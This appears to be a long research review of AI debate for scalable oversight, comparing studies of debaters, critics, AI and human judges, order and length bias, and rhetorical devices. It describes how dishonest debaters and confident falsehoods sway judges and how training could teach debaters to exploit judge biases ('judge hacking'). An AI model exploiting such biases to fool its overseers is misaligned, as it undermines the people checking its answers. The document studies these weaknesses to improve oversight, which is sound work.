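Even copies of one model may argue unequally well if one of them has to defend something the model thinks is false. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, researchers asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) 300 questions of opinion, most of them moral dilemmas. The researchers kept the 145 questions where rewording did not change any model's view. The models then debated each other, arguing both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. All four had higher Elo ratings when they defended their own view.

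This does not necessarily mean they argued better. The researchers also had a version of GPT-5 compare pairs of arguments by the same model, one for its own view and one against it, without being told which was which. GPT-5 tended to prefer the argument against the model's own view, rating it clearer and more relevant. These arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the other side more.

Both results would make sense if the judge often shared the debaters' opinions. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave 24 verdicts on each question in the main format, and on average about 85% of them favoured the same side, regardless of which models were debating. The researchers think the judge's own beliefs explain much of this. So a model defending its own view may have won with a slightly worse argument because the judge already agreed with it.

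A judge who has not read the story has no such opinion about a QuALITY question, but the debaters do. When Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the story, it chose the correct answer 92.5% of the time. So in more than nine out of ten debates between copies of the model, any advantage from arguing sincerely probably went to the honest side.

Khan and colleagues found that debaters arguing for the wrong answer often conceded. If they always conceded, the judge would be right every time, but researchers would learn nothing about debate. The team rewrote the instructions to discourage concessions, and they recommend QuALITY partly because its tempting wrong answers make concessions rarer.

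### Mistakes by the dishonest side

Michael and colleagues raise the main objection to results like theirs. Their participants may have missed winning strategies for a dishonest debater, or may have given up too easily. If so, part of the high accuracy was due to mistakes by the dishonest side, and accuracy could fall once debaters stopped making them.

The debates that judges got wrong are weak evidence that better debaters would make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues found that the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of these debates, and Khan and colleagues found that the honest side had used evidence poorly in 67% of theirs. Better debaters would avoid such mistakes, but these are all debates that the honest side lost, which is where its mistakes matter most. Finding the dishonest side's costly mistakes would require studying the debates that it lost.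 Michael and colleagues explain that this is difficult because the reader has to think of a better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it or the opponent would have exposed it.

Relatively few such mistakes would cancel the expected gain. Judges got 16% of the human debates wrong. If the honest debater had won all of those debates in which they missed evidence, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 91%. But if dishonest debaters had also been better, and had won one in eleven of the debates they lost, accuracy would have fallen back to 84%.

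There is some evidence that, over the range of ability tested, honest debaters at least kept up as dishonest ones improved. People acting as consultants for a wrong answer fooled judges about three times as often as GPT-4 did, yet judges were no less accurate in debates between people than in debates between copies of GPT-4. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, selecting arguments made consultants better at defending wrong answers, but it also made judges more accurate in debates.

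Judges' accuracy could start to fall once both debaters reliably find all the evidence in a story. After that, debaters can improve only in how they present the evidence, and the experiment with quotations suggests that presentation favours the wrong answer. None of the experiments with GPT-4-Turbo reached that point, since honest debaters were still missing good quotations. Michael and colleagues propose putting debaters under more pressure to win, to reveal any dishonest strategy that works. The debate training of 2026 applies more of that pressure, but on other tasks.

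Stronger debaters would still have little opportunity to use obfuscated arguments on this task. Both sides can reread the whole story, so if one makes a false claim, the other can look for the passage that contradicts it. A rising trend on QuALITY is evidence about debates in which both debaters can find the flaw. It cannot show how accurate the judge would be when the evidence fills a library, or when finding the error takes more computing power than either side has.

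## Matched debaters when the judge has the same material

In the reading experiments, the judge depended on the debaters for every fact about the story. If the judge can see everything the debaters see, the debaters can help only by knowing more or reasoning better. This is closer to the intended use of debate, since a supervisor will often have the whole proof or program and still be unable to tell whether it is right. It is also a harder test of debate, because the judge may do just as well without hearing the debaters.

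### The first comparison across tasks

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran debates on 128 questions from each of nine sets. Three sets came with a text that only the debaters could read. Five had no text and covered college-level knowledge, common misconceptions, graduate science, school mathematics and formal logic. The ninth used images that both the debaters and the judge could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, all far behind current models.

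On the five sets without a text, judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Compared with answering alone, GPT-3.5 did better with a debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no reliable difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma was too weak to learn much from the arguments, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger debater to learn from. That would explain why these judges didn't improve, but not why they got worse. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that models get far more training in answering questions than in judging debates.

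A review of 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly covered 12 about formal logic and 12 about common misconceptions. In 11 of the logic debates, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument. A more skilled honest debater would not have helped much in those cases. In six of the debates about misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had interpreted it in its own favour. Only two were lost because the honest debater had argued obviously poorly.

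This may be why better debaters made less difference than in the reading task. On the questions without a text, the five debaters' ratings and the accuracy of the verdicts both varied less. A 500-point lead on this rating scale means odds of 10 to 1, so the ratings are not directly comparable with those of Khan and colleagues. Both Gemini judges also rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, possibly because models prefer text written by models from their own family.

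In another comparison, the model chose which answer to defend. On questions without a text, it chose correctly 84% of the time. In consultancy, judges found the model about equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. When it faced an opponent, judges were much better at noticing wrong choices, but they also rejected more right ones. For the strongest judge, overall accuracy on these questions was about the same with an opponent as in consultancy.

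### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied which judges benefit from debate. In their version, one copy of a model writes and defends an answer, and a second copy acts as critic. The critic may agree or disagree, so neither copy has to defend something it considers false. In the baseline, the first copy defends its answer without a critic.

The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The judge saw the problem and the proposed answer, but could not run the programs or see the correct solutions to the puzzles.

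Most of the proposed answers were right, so a judge could score well on accuracy by accepting everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1. For one type of verdict, such as "correct", let $h$ be the number of times the judge gives it rightly, $f$ the number of times it gives it wrongly, and $m$ the number of times it should have given it but did not. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{2h + f + m}$$

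and macro-F1 is the average of the $F_1$ scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 75 of 100 answers are right and the judge accepts all of them, its accuracy is 75%. Its $F_1$ is 0.86 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

| Debater and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74%, 65% | 14.0 (7.3 with simpler instructions) |
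| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68%, 59% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |

How far a judge trailed its debater at solving the problems does not explain whether it benefited. Qwen3-4B was 13 points behind and gained nothing, while Qwen3.5-35B was only 9 points behind and gained a lot. All the debaters were better at recognising right answers than at producing them, including the two whose judges did not benefit, so that gap does not explain the difference either.

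The gains did follow the critic-judge gap, which is the critic's macro-F1 minus the score of a judge who has seen only the proposed answer. The gap was clearly positive in the three pairings where debate helped, slightly negative for the gpt-oss models, and only 0.7 points for Qwen3-4B. In the three successful pairings, judges who had heard the critic scored within 3 points of the critic but did not surpass it, so they would probably also have missed any flaw that the critic missed.

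In all three pairings, judges accepted fewer wrong answers in debates than in consultancies. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, accepted a wrong answer in 18.3% of consultancies and 8.3% of debates. But some of the benefit came from agreement, because a critic who is free to agree can also provide a second opinion. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the proposed answer, it rejected a correct answer in 21% of its verdicts. This fell below 1% when it also saw the critic's opening statement.

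### Checking what the critic says

A judge can benefit from a good critic only if it uses the criticism. In one programming problem, the task was to build a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a requested total. The total for $n$ nodes cannot be below $2n - 1$, but the proposed program rejected only totals below $n$. Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, worked through the examples in the problem and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge rederived it and made up a test with three nodes and a requested total of three. The program's tree had a total of five, so the judge rejected the program.

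The gpt-oss judge failed to do this in another case. The critic correctly said that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that it handled zero separately, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

To see how common each pattern was, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself. In the three successful pairings, judges nearly always checked, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of the sampled consultancies and 31% of the debates, and Qwen3-4B in 67% and 53%, yet neither judge's score changed much. If the critic is about as reliable as the judge, relying on the critic instead of checking leaves the score about the same, so it is hard to know whether more checking would have helped these two judges.

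Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Full debates were no better than debates that stopped there, and in the successful pairings the two formats led to the same verdict 94–99% of the time. For the Claude models, stopping early cut the cost from $1.55 to $0.76 per puzzle. Using a second consultant instead of a critic made no reliable difference for Qwen3.5-35B and made Qwen3-4B's verdicts worse. These results come from finished models, so they do not show whether rebuttals would help in training.

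Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Both puzzle pairings benefited, and the judges could solve few of the puzzles themselves, so general difficulty might explain part of the pattern. The two null results also do not rule out gains of up to about 3 to 5 points.

Experiments of this kind also need a reliable answer key. In earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty tasks and tests. One task asked for a list of dates that included both the start and end dates, but the test expected one date fewer. Faults like this can cause correct debaters and judges to be scored as wrong. An automated review found problems in 57% of the tasks.

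### Parity with the opponent and parity with the judge

Elasky and colleagues also replaced the judge while leaving the debates unchanged. They gave the transcripts from the first Qwen pairing to Qwen3.5-122B, so the same model wrote, criticised and judged the answer. They then tried simpler instructions, which no longer told the judge to distrust the proposer and work through a test of its own.

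| Judge | Instructions | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

The two debaters were equally capable throughout, and the score after a debate hardly changed with a stronger judge. Debate added less because the stronger judge scored higher without a critic. Most of the reason for holding a debate therefore disappeared when the critic and judge were equally capable, but the verdicts were still not random. Random guessing on these problems would have scored about 0.47.

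The two opponents were evenly matched in all five pairings, including the three where debate helped most, so the results don't support the objection to debate between equals. A small gain over consultancy doesn't support it either, because it can mean that the judge already knew what the critic had to say. If people supervise systems far better than themselves at spotting errors, they will have plenty to learn from a critic, and the harder problem will be checking what it tells them.

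### Experts who disagree without being told to

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of different models hard multiple-choice questions and kept the 620 on which exactly one model was right. Two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, acted as judges. They averaged 49.2% accuracy after a debate and 57.0% after reading two experts who had argued separately.

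The questions had more than two possible answers, and the judges were right only 19.6% of the time on their own, so 49.2% is a large improvement. On these questions, the weaker expert in each pair was right about 35% of the time and the stronger one about 65%, so a judge who always believed the stronger expert would have done better than one who listened to the debate.

Jiang and colleagues proposed having the experts cooperate instead. Each looks for the exact point of disagreement and may change its mind. This raised accuracy to 62.1%, still slightly below the accuracy of always believing the stronger expert. The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge almost always accepted what they agreed on. The method therefore relies on the experts being honest, which the researchers assume, and leaves little for the judge to do. Stronger judges, however, did slightly better with debate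 than with cooperation.

### People as judges

Debates between equal models have helped people even when the debaters had no text hidden from the judges. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement from a pair in three short turns. The debaters knew much more about the subjects than the judges did.

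One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States had banned them, and the false one was that it had funded research and then decided they were not viable. The honest debater cited Concorde, which entered service in 1976. The opposing debater argued that no reliable supersonic airliner existed and that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

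The 92 people who judged a debate were right 41.3% of the time beforehand and 57.6% afterwards. Of the 54 who started out wrong, 19 changed to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who started out right changed to the wrong one. After consultancy, 16 of the 39 who started out wrong changed to the right answer, and 18 of the 41 who started out right changed to the wrong one. Consultancy also increased people's confidence more, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 for debate.

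The debate nearly doubled the odds of a correct verdict, equivalent to about 114 Elo points. Final accuracy was still only 57.6%, because many judges had started with the wrong answer. With 92 verdicts, that is not reliably above 50%, or above the 48.8% that followed consultancy. The better evidence for debate is that when judges changed their minds, they mostly moved toward the right answer.

The rules may also have made lying harder. Each debater had to defend a general position as well as the specific statement, which stopped the two sides from moving towards the same claim. In the example, the dishonest debater therefore had to deny that a working supersonic airliner existed. Without this rule, it could have admitted that Concorde flew and disputed only the ban.

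Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested whether debate still works when people already hold strong views. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, they recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged factual claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o played both debaters and had reference sources to cite, so the judges did not have quite the same material as the debaters.

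Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancies. Sceptics and people with mainstream views each gained 7 percentage points from debate. In consultancies, sceptics' accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.3%, but the accuracy of people with mainstream views fell from 63.4% to about 56%. When people with mainstream views began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, they kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time. In debates, one debater always defended the answer they had started with.

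### Models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same Claude Opus 4.5 debates to several AI judges, with much less consistent results.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

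Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma-3-4B's loss were statistically significant. Most of the larger models already knew the answers, so they had little to gain from the debaters' knowledge. The human judges knew far less, so they were in a similar position to judges who have not read the story.

The debaters were copies of one model, but an even match cannot alone explain why Gemma-3-4B ended up near chance, because GPT-5.2 judged the same debates and was right 90% of the time. Gemma performed well alone and lost 25 points with the debates, so it had stopped using information it used when judging alone. A strong preference for one speaking position could produce this result. Carro and colleagues showed each debate in both orders, so a judge that always chose the first speaker would be right exactly half the time.

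They tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is neither too close to the debaters in ability nor too far behind them. Claude Sonnet 4 might be too close, and the small open models too weak to assess the arguments. GPT-5.2 does not fit this explanation well, since it was also close to the debaters but improved. People do not fit it neatly either, though they differ from small models in many ways besides general ability.

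Giving AI judges a human persona improved their accuracy in one setting. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the COVID-19 debates while playing people with the participants' ages, politics and views on the disease. It was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters also knew these details, compared with 69.8% without a persona. When Carro and colleagues told AI judges to hold true or false beliefs about each topic, the five larger models were right between 50.8% and 60.9% of the time after a debate. The researchers also told the judges to change their minds if the debate gave them good reason, and some of the models may have struggled to follow both instructions.

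### Panels of judges

A panel might reduce these errors if its members make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues grouped the verdicts of people who had read the same debate into threes and took each group's majority verdict. These majorities were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Most of this improvement came from the debate, since individuals in a similar pooled sample were right 61.3% of the time. In one of the experiments that supplied these verdicts, people then discussed the debate for a few minutes and answered again, but their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%.

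For the AI panels, the researchers gave some members a true belief about the general topic and the others a false one, and one side always had one more member than the other. In panels made up only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion mostly led members to join the majority. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop came from panels where the majority started with the true belief, in which accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

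Members holding the minority view abandoned their answer more often when the belief they had been given was true than when it was false.

| Panel | Correct minority members who gave way | Incorrect minority members who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges drawn from different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges drawn from different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

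In the three-copy panels, correct minority members gave way more often than incorrect ones, despite being slightly more confident (81.5 against 78.7 on a 100-point scale). Carro and colleagues think this could challenge the idea that lies are harder to defend than to refute. They also suggest that the models may instead have held false beliefs more firmly because of how they responded to the instructions. The difference in how often members of these panels gave way was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for confidence.

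Seven judges from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when they discussed the debate, while seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not have come from using different models. Adding more copies did not reliably help. If all the judges on a panel share a weakness, an argument that fools one of them may fool them all.

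## What decides the verdict when the arguments are balanced

A judge who finds two cases about equally convincing still has to choose one. Something besides the merits of the arguments can then tip the decision, such as which side spoke first, which wrote more, or what the judge believed beforehand. The logistic model can represent this with a bias term $b$, also in log-odds, which favours one side whether or not that side is right. For equally skilled debaters,

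$$P(\text{correct verdict}) = s(t \pm b)$$

with a plus sign when the bias favours the correct answer and a minus sign when it favours the wrong one.

Suppose $t$ is 0.2, so an unbiased judge would be right 55% of the time. Suppose also that the bias triples the favoured side's odds of winning and is equally likely to help either answer. The judge is then right 78.6% of the time when the bias helps the correct answer and 28.9% of the time when it helps the wrong one. On average the judge is right 53.7% of the time, but 74.8% of the verdicts go to the side the bias favours.

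| Truth advantage (odds) | Accuracy without bias | Accuracy with a 3-to-1 bias | Verdicts that follow the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.2 to 1 | 55% | 53.7% | 74.8% |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 70% | 70% |
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 85.7% | 60.7% |
| 27 to 1 | 96.4% | 94.4% | 54.4% |

Verdicts can therefore be close to 50% accurate without being random. In the second row, someone who knew which side the bias favoured could predict three-quarters of the verdicts without reading the debates.

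When the truth advantage is weak, a bias that favors a random side barely lowers accuracy, because accuracy is already close to chance. Accuracy falls much further if the wrong side can make the bias favor it. If the bias always favored the wrong side, accuracy in the second row would be 28.9%. Debaters cannot choose who speaks first, but they can choose how much to write and how certain to sound, and training may teach them which choices exploit the judge's biases (judge hacking). Two equally skilled debaters should exploit a bias equally well, so the effects cancel, unless the honest side holds back or the trick works better for false claims.

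### Order and length

To measure order bias, researchers show a judge the same two answers twice, in opposite orders. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four AI judges this way on 1,200 pairs each and required them to pick a winner every time. GPT-OSS-120b picked the same position in both orders, and so changed its winner, for 24% of the pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 53%.

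The bias varies a lot between judges. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs. It chose the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave order-dependent verdicts on only 142 pairs, choosing the second summary both times in 68 and the first both times in 38.

The order in which a judge sees two answers matters most when they are close in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested six small models as judges of which of two school texts was easier to understand. Teachers had already compared the texts, so the researchers knew how far apart the two texts in each pair were. The table gives the share of pairs on which a judge chose the same text in both orders.

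| Judge | Closest quarter of pairs | Furthest quarter of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% |

A judge choosing at random would pick the same text twice on 50% of pairs. Gemma-3-4B was far less consistent than that on close pairs because it nearly always chose whichever text came first.

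The logistic model predicts this pattern, since a bias of a given size can overturn a small difference in quality but not a large one. Brocai and Becker find it fairly reassuring because they want to rank many texts, and mixing up two nearly equal ones hardly changes a ranking. It is less reassuring for debate, where a supervisor wants the right answer to each question and a weak truth advantage makes every debate a close pair. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve and tasks get harder. However, their texts differed in readability rather than truth, so the comparison with debate is only an analogy.

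The direction of the bias can also change with the task. When GPT-5.4-mini's verdict depended on the order of the two texts, it favoured the first 97% of the time for school texts but only 3% of the time for student essays. A correction fitted to one task could therefore make the bias worse on another.

Holding each debate in both orders shows which verdicts depend on the order, but it doesn't settle them. Suppose the two verdicts are independent, apart from the bias and the truth advantage. When they agree, the odds that they are right are

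$$e^{t+b} \times e^{t-b} = e^{2t}$$

so the bias cancels out completely. With $t$ = 0.2 and a 3-to-1 bias, the two verdicts agree in 38% of debates and are right in 60% of those. The other 62% of debates remain undecided.

Length bias seems to depend more on the judge's ability. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen AI judges and found a strong preference for longer answers among the cheap ones and none among the frontier models. Length bias is harder to correct for than order bias because researchers can swap two answers without changing them, but lengthening an answer changes its content. If a judge keeps choosing long answers, researchers cannot tell from its verdicts alone whether it is biased toward length or the long answers were better. They need outside evidence, such as human ratings, or an assumption about how quality and length are related.

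### Rhetorical tricks in detective stories

People are also open to such influences. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom the story's readers had suspected most. Both debaters had the full story and were told not to invent facts, while the judges saw only the debate.

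In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device. That side kept returning to the facts it had opened with (anchoring), padded its case with extra words and an extra reason, wrote in professional-sounding jargon, or used a fallacy such as a false dilemma. Each device appeared equally often on the culprit's side and the innocent suspect's, which let the researchers separate its effect from the effect of being right. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for a correct verdict.

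Together, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). In the model's terms, this is a bias of about 0.37, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds by 1.44 or adding about 64 Elo points. The estimates for single devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for padding, but none was statistically significant alone.

Participants were right only about 52% of the time, so arguing for the correct answer gave a debater almost no advantage for a device to overcome. Participants also couldn't tell when they were right. Those who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and more confident participants were slightly more likely to have sided with the debater using a device.

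Participants who spotted the device reached no more accurate verdicts than those who didn't. When asked afterwards, 30% correctly named the side that had used one. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but the side that uses a device can also be right, so distrusting it does not identify the culprit. Participants also reported biased arguing in 49% of the debates without a device, nearly as often as in those with one (55%).

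Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from the 8.6 points about debates between equals. The researchers first tried each altered debate on six AI judges, and kept it only if at least one moved towards the side using the device and none moved away. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out the fallacy or explained the jargon. A capable opponent might have done so, or used the same device. The experiment therefore measures how susceptible judges are to an unanswered trick, and we don't know how much of the effect would remain after a proper reply.

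Participants were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an order effect, but each story used only one speaking order. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. The stories also differed greatly in difficulty, with accuracy ranging from 29% to 72% among participants who explained their verdicts. With only four stories, nobody can separate the effect of order from the effect of the story.

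Judges can sometimes rely on physical evidence instead of style. In one story, about a stolen diamond necklace, the decisive clue was a set of heel marks. Of the judges who based their verdict on physical evidence, 29 out of 34 were right, compared with 4 out of 16 who gave other reasons. Many in the second group suspected a colonel because his large pockets could have held the necklace. In another story, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest, so telling judges to look for it would not always work.

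### Forceful lies against plain truths

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested AI judges on a more lopsided contest using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead people and models into common mistakes. One question asks which Spanish football club with a white and black kit, called "Real" something, helped found La Liga. The correct answer is Real Unión, but Real Madrid is far more famous. One copy of a model explained the correct answer neutrally, a second argued for the wrong one with total confidence and emotional language, and a third judged. Neither side could reply to the other.

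The researchers wanted confident mistakes to count for more, so they weighted each verdict by the judge's confidence $c_i$:

$$\text{weighted error rate} = \frac{\sum_{\text{wrong verdicts}} c_i}{\sum_{\text{all verdicts}} c_i}$$

A judge that gets 20 out of 100 questions wrong with a confidence of 0.9, and the other 80 right with a confidence of 0.6, has an error rate of 20%, which rises to 27% when each verdict is weighted by its confidence.

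All five models, small open ones with 3 to 14 billion parameters, sometimes chose the forceful falsehood with high confidence. Most were least prone to this when both answers were limited to about 90 to 120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter answers left out detail the judge needed and that longer ones gave the liar more room for rhetoric. Most of the models also had higher weighted error rates on ordinary questions than on those designed to be tricky.

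Both sides were the same model, but the instructions allowed only the liar to persuade, which gave it a lead in the skill term $d$. The result suggests a risk in the honest side holding back, but it provides little evidence about two debaters who are both trying to win.

### Advocates in hard legal cases

A difference in skill between two advocates can decide a close case. Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. At least one judge had dissented in each appeal, which the researchers took as a sign that competent lawyers could disagree about the result. Four models wrote arguments for both parties in every case. Twenty AI judges, counting the same model at different reasoning settings separately, then read one argument from each side and decided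 the case.

The researchers assigned advocates to parties at random. If only the merits of the cases had mattered, each advocate would have won about half the time. Instead, the stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of cases on average, depending on the judge. In the most uneven pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won 63% of cases with the least responsive judge (a lead of about 93 Elo points) and just over 90% with the most responsive (about 392 points).

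Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the verdict in 11% of trials when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge and 58% when GPT-5 nano judged with minimal reasoning. Deciding by coin toss would have changed it in 50%. Only eight of the twenty judges consistently preferred the first or second party, so much of the effect came from inconsistent judging. Suttle and Lillis ran this test only on GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, because order should matter least when the advocates differ greatly in skill. It would presumably matter more between equally good advocates.

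A judge can resist strong advocates and still be a poor judge, as GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning shows. On average, its verdicts depended less on the advocates than any other judge's did. But when it read a single argument for the other party after deciding a case alone, it switched sides 82% of the time. It seems to have been unable to tell which of two competing arguments was better. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched in only 7% to 11% of cases, which suggests that its verdicts rested on its own assessment of the cases.

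These cases have no agreed answer, so the experiment cannot measure accuracy, and following the better advocate was not always a mistake. Some of the persuasion came from the substance of the legal arguments. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argued against a copy of itself, and one side was given a summary of the arguments from the real case. That side won more often in all eight comparisons, with win rates from 51% to 68%.

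Other influences on the verdict had less to do with the law. The advocate who made more separate arguments won 59% of the time when Qwen3-8B judged in its reasoning mode, but 43% when Gemini 3 Pro judged on a small reasoning budget. Two law graduates compared pairs of arguments for the same party and agreed on which was more persuasive in 100 of 180 pairs. Neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive advocate.

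### People listening to rival experts

In their study of American juries in the 1960s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel proposed the liberation hypothesis, which holds that jurors follow the evidence when it clearly favours one side but feel free to let their sympathies decide when it is evenly balanced. This is the same idea as a bias term that matters only when $t$ is small.

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested rival experts on questions with known answers. Their 324 students answered mathematics problems with two answer choices, earning 50 cents for a right answer and losing 50 cents for a wrong one. Before each problem, two of the students saw the correct answer and became the experts. One expert earned money when the other students chose the right answer, and the second earned money when they chose the wrong one. Everyone knew this, but only the experts knew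 which was which.

The experts had the same information and opposite interests, much like two AI debaters. When each could only name an answer, the contest usually didn't help the other participants. When the experts could also give reasons and reply to each other, the other participants did better, even though the dishonest expert lied every time.

The benefit was much larger on easy problems. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, called a problem hard if fewer than half of the students working alone got it right. The table gives the researchers' estimates of average earnings per problem.

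| Condition | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 29 cents | 2 cents |
| Experts name an answer | 25 cents | 13 cents |
| Experts also exchange reasons | 45 cents | 12 cents |
| Experts name an answer and pay $1 for lying | 44 cents | 36 cents |

When the experts gave reasons, students earned close to the maximum of 50 cents on easy problems. On hard problems, they earned no more than when the experts only named an answer. That comparison puts the arguments at a slight disadvantage, because experts who only named an answer sometimes both told the truth, whereas those who gave reasons always disagreed. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that the reasoning on hard problems was too difficult to follow, or that the experts just accused each other of lying.

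On hard problems, a small fine for lying worked far better than an exchange of reasons, but the experimenters could impose it only because they knew the answers. A supervisor who needs a debate to find the answer can fine a liar only on a sample of questions that someone later checks.

Jurors who cannot decide between experts may also disregard both. Margaret Kovera's *Expert Evidence* describes research in which an opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of expert evidence in general, but no better at recognising flawed methods. A judge who disregards both sides falls back on prior beliefs, as the AI judge probably did in the debates on opinion questions described earlier.

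### Errors that judges and debaters share

Prior beliefs do the most harm when the judge and the debaters are wrong about the same things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. It found that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

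A judge's preference for models similar to itself matters little when two copies of one model debate, since both resemble the judge equally. It could decide a debate between two different models of equal measured skill if one is related to the judge.

Bias is more serious when the judge shares the debaters' mistakes, because it then always opposes the truth instead of falling at random. As described earlier, the dishonest side may already have an edge on questions that both copies of a model get wrong. If the judge also gets them wrong, a 3-to-1 bias would cancel a truth advantage of ln 3.

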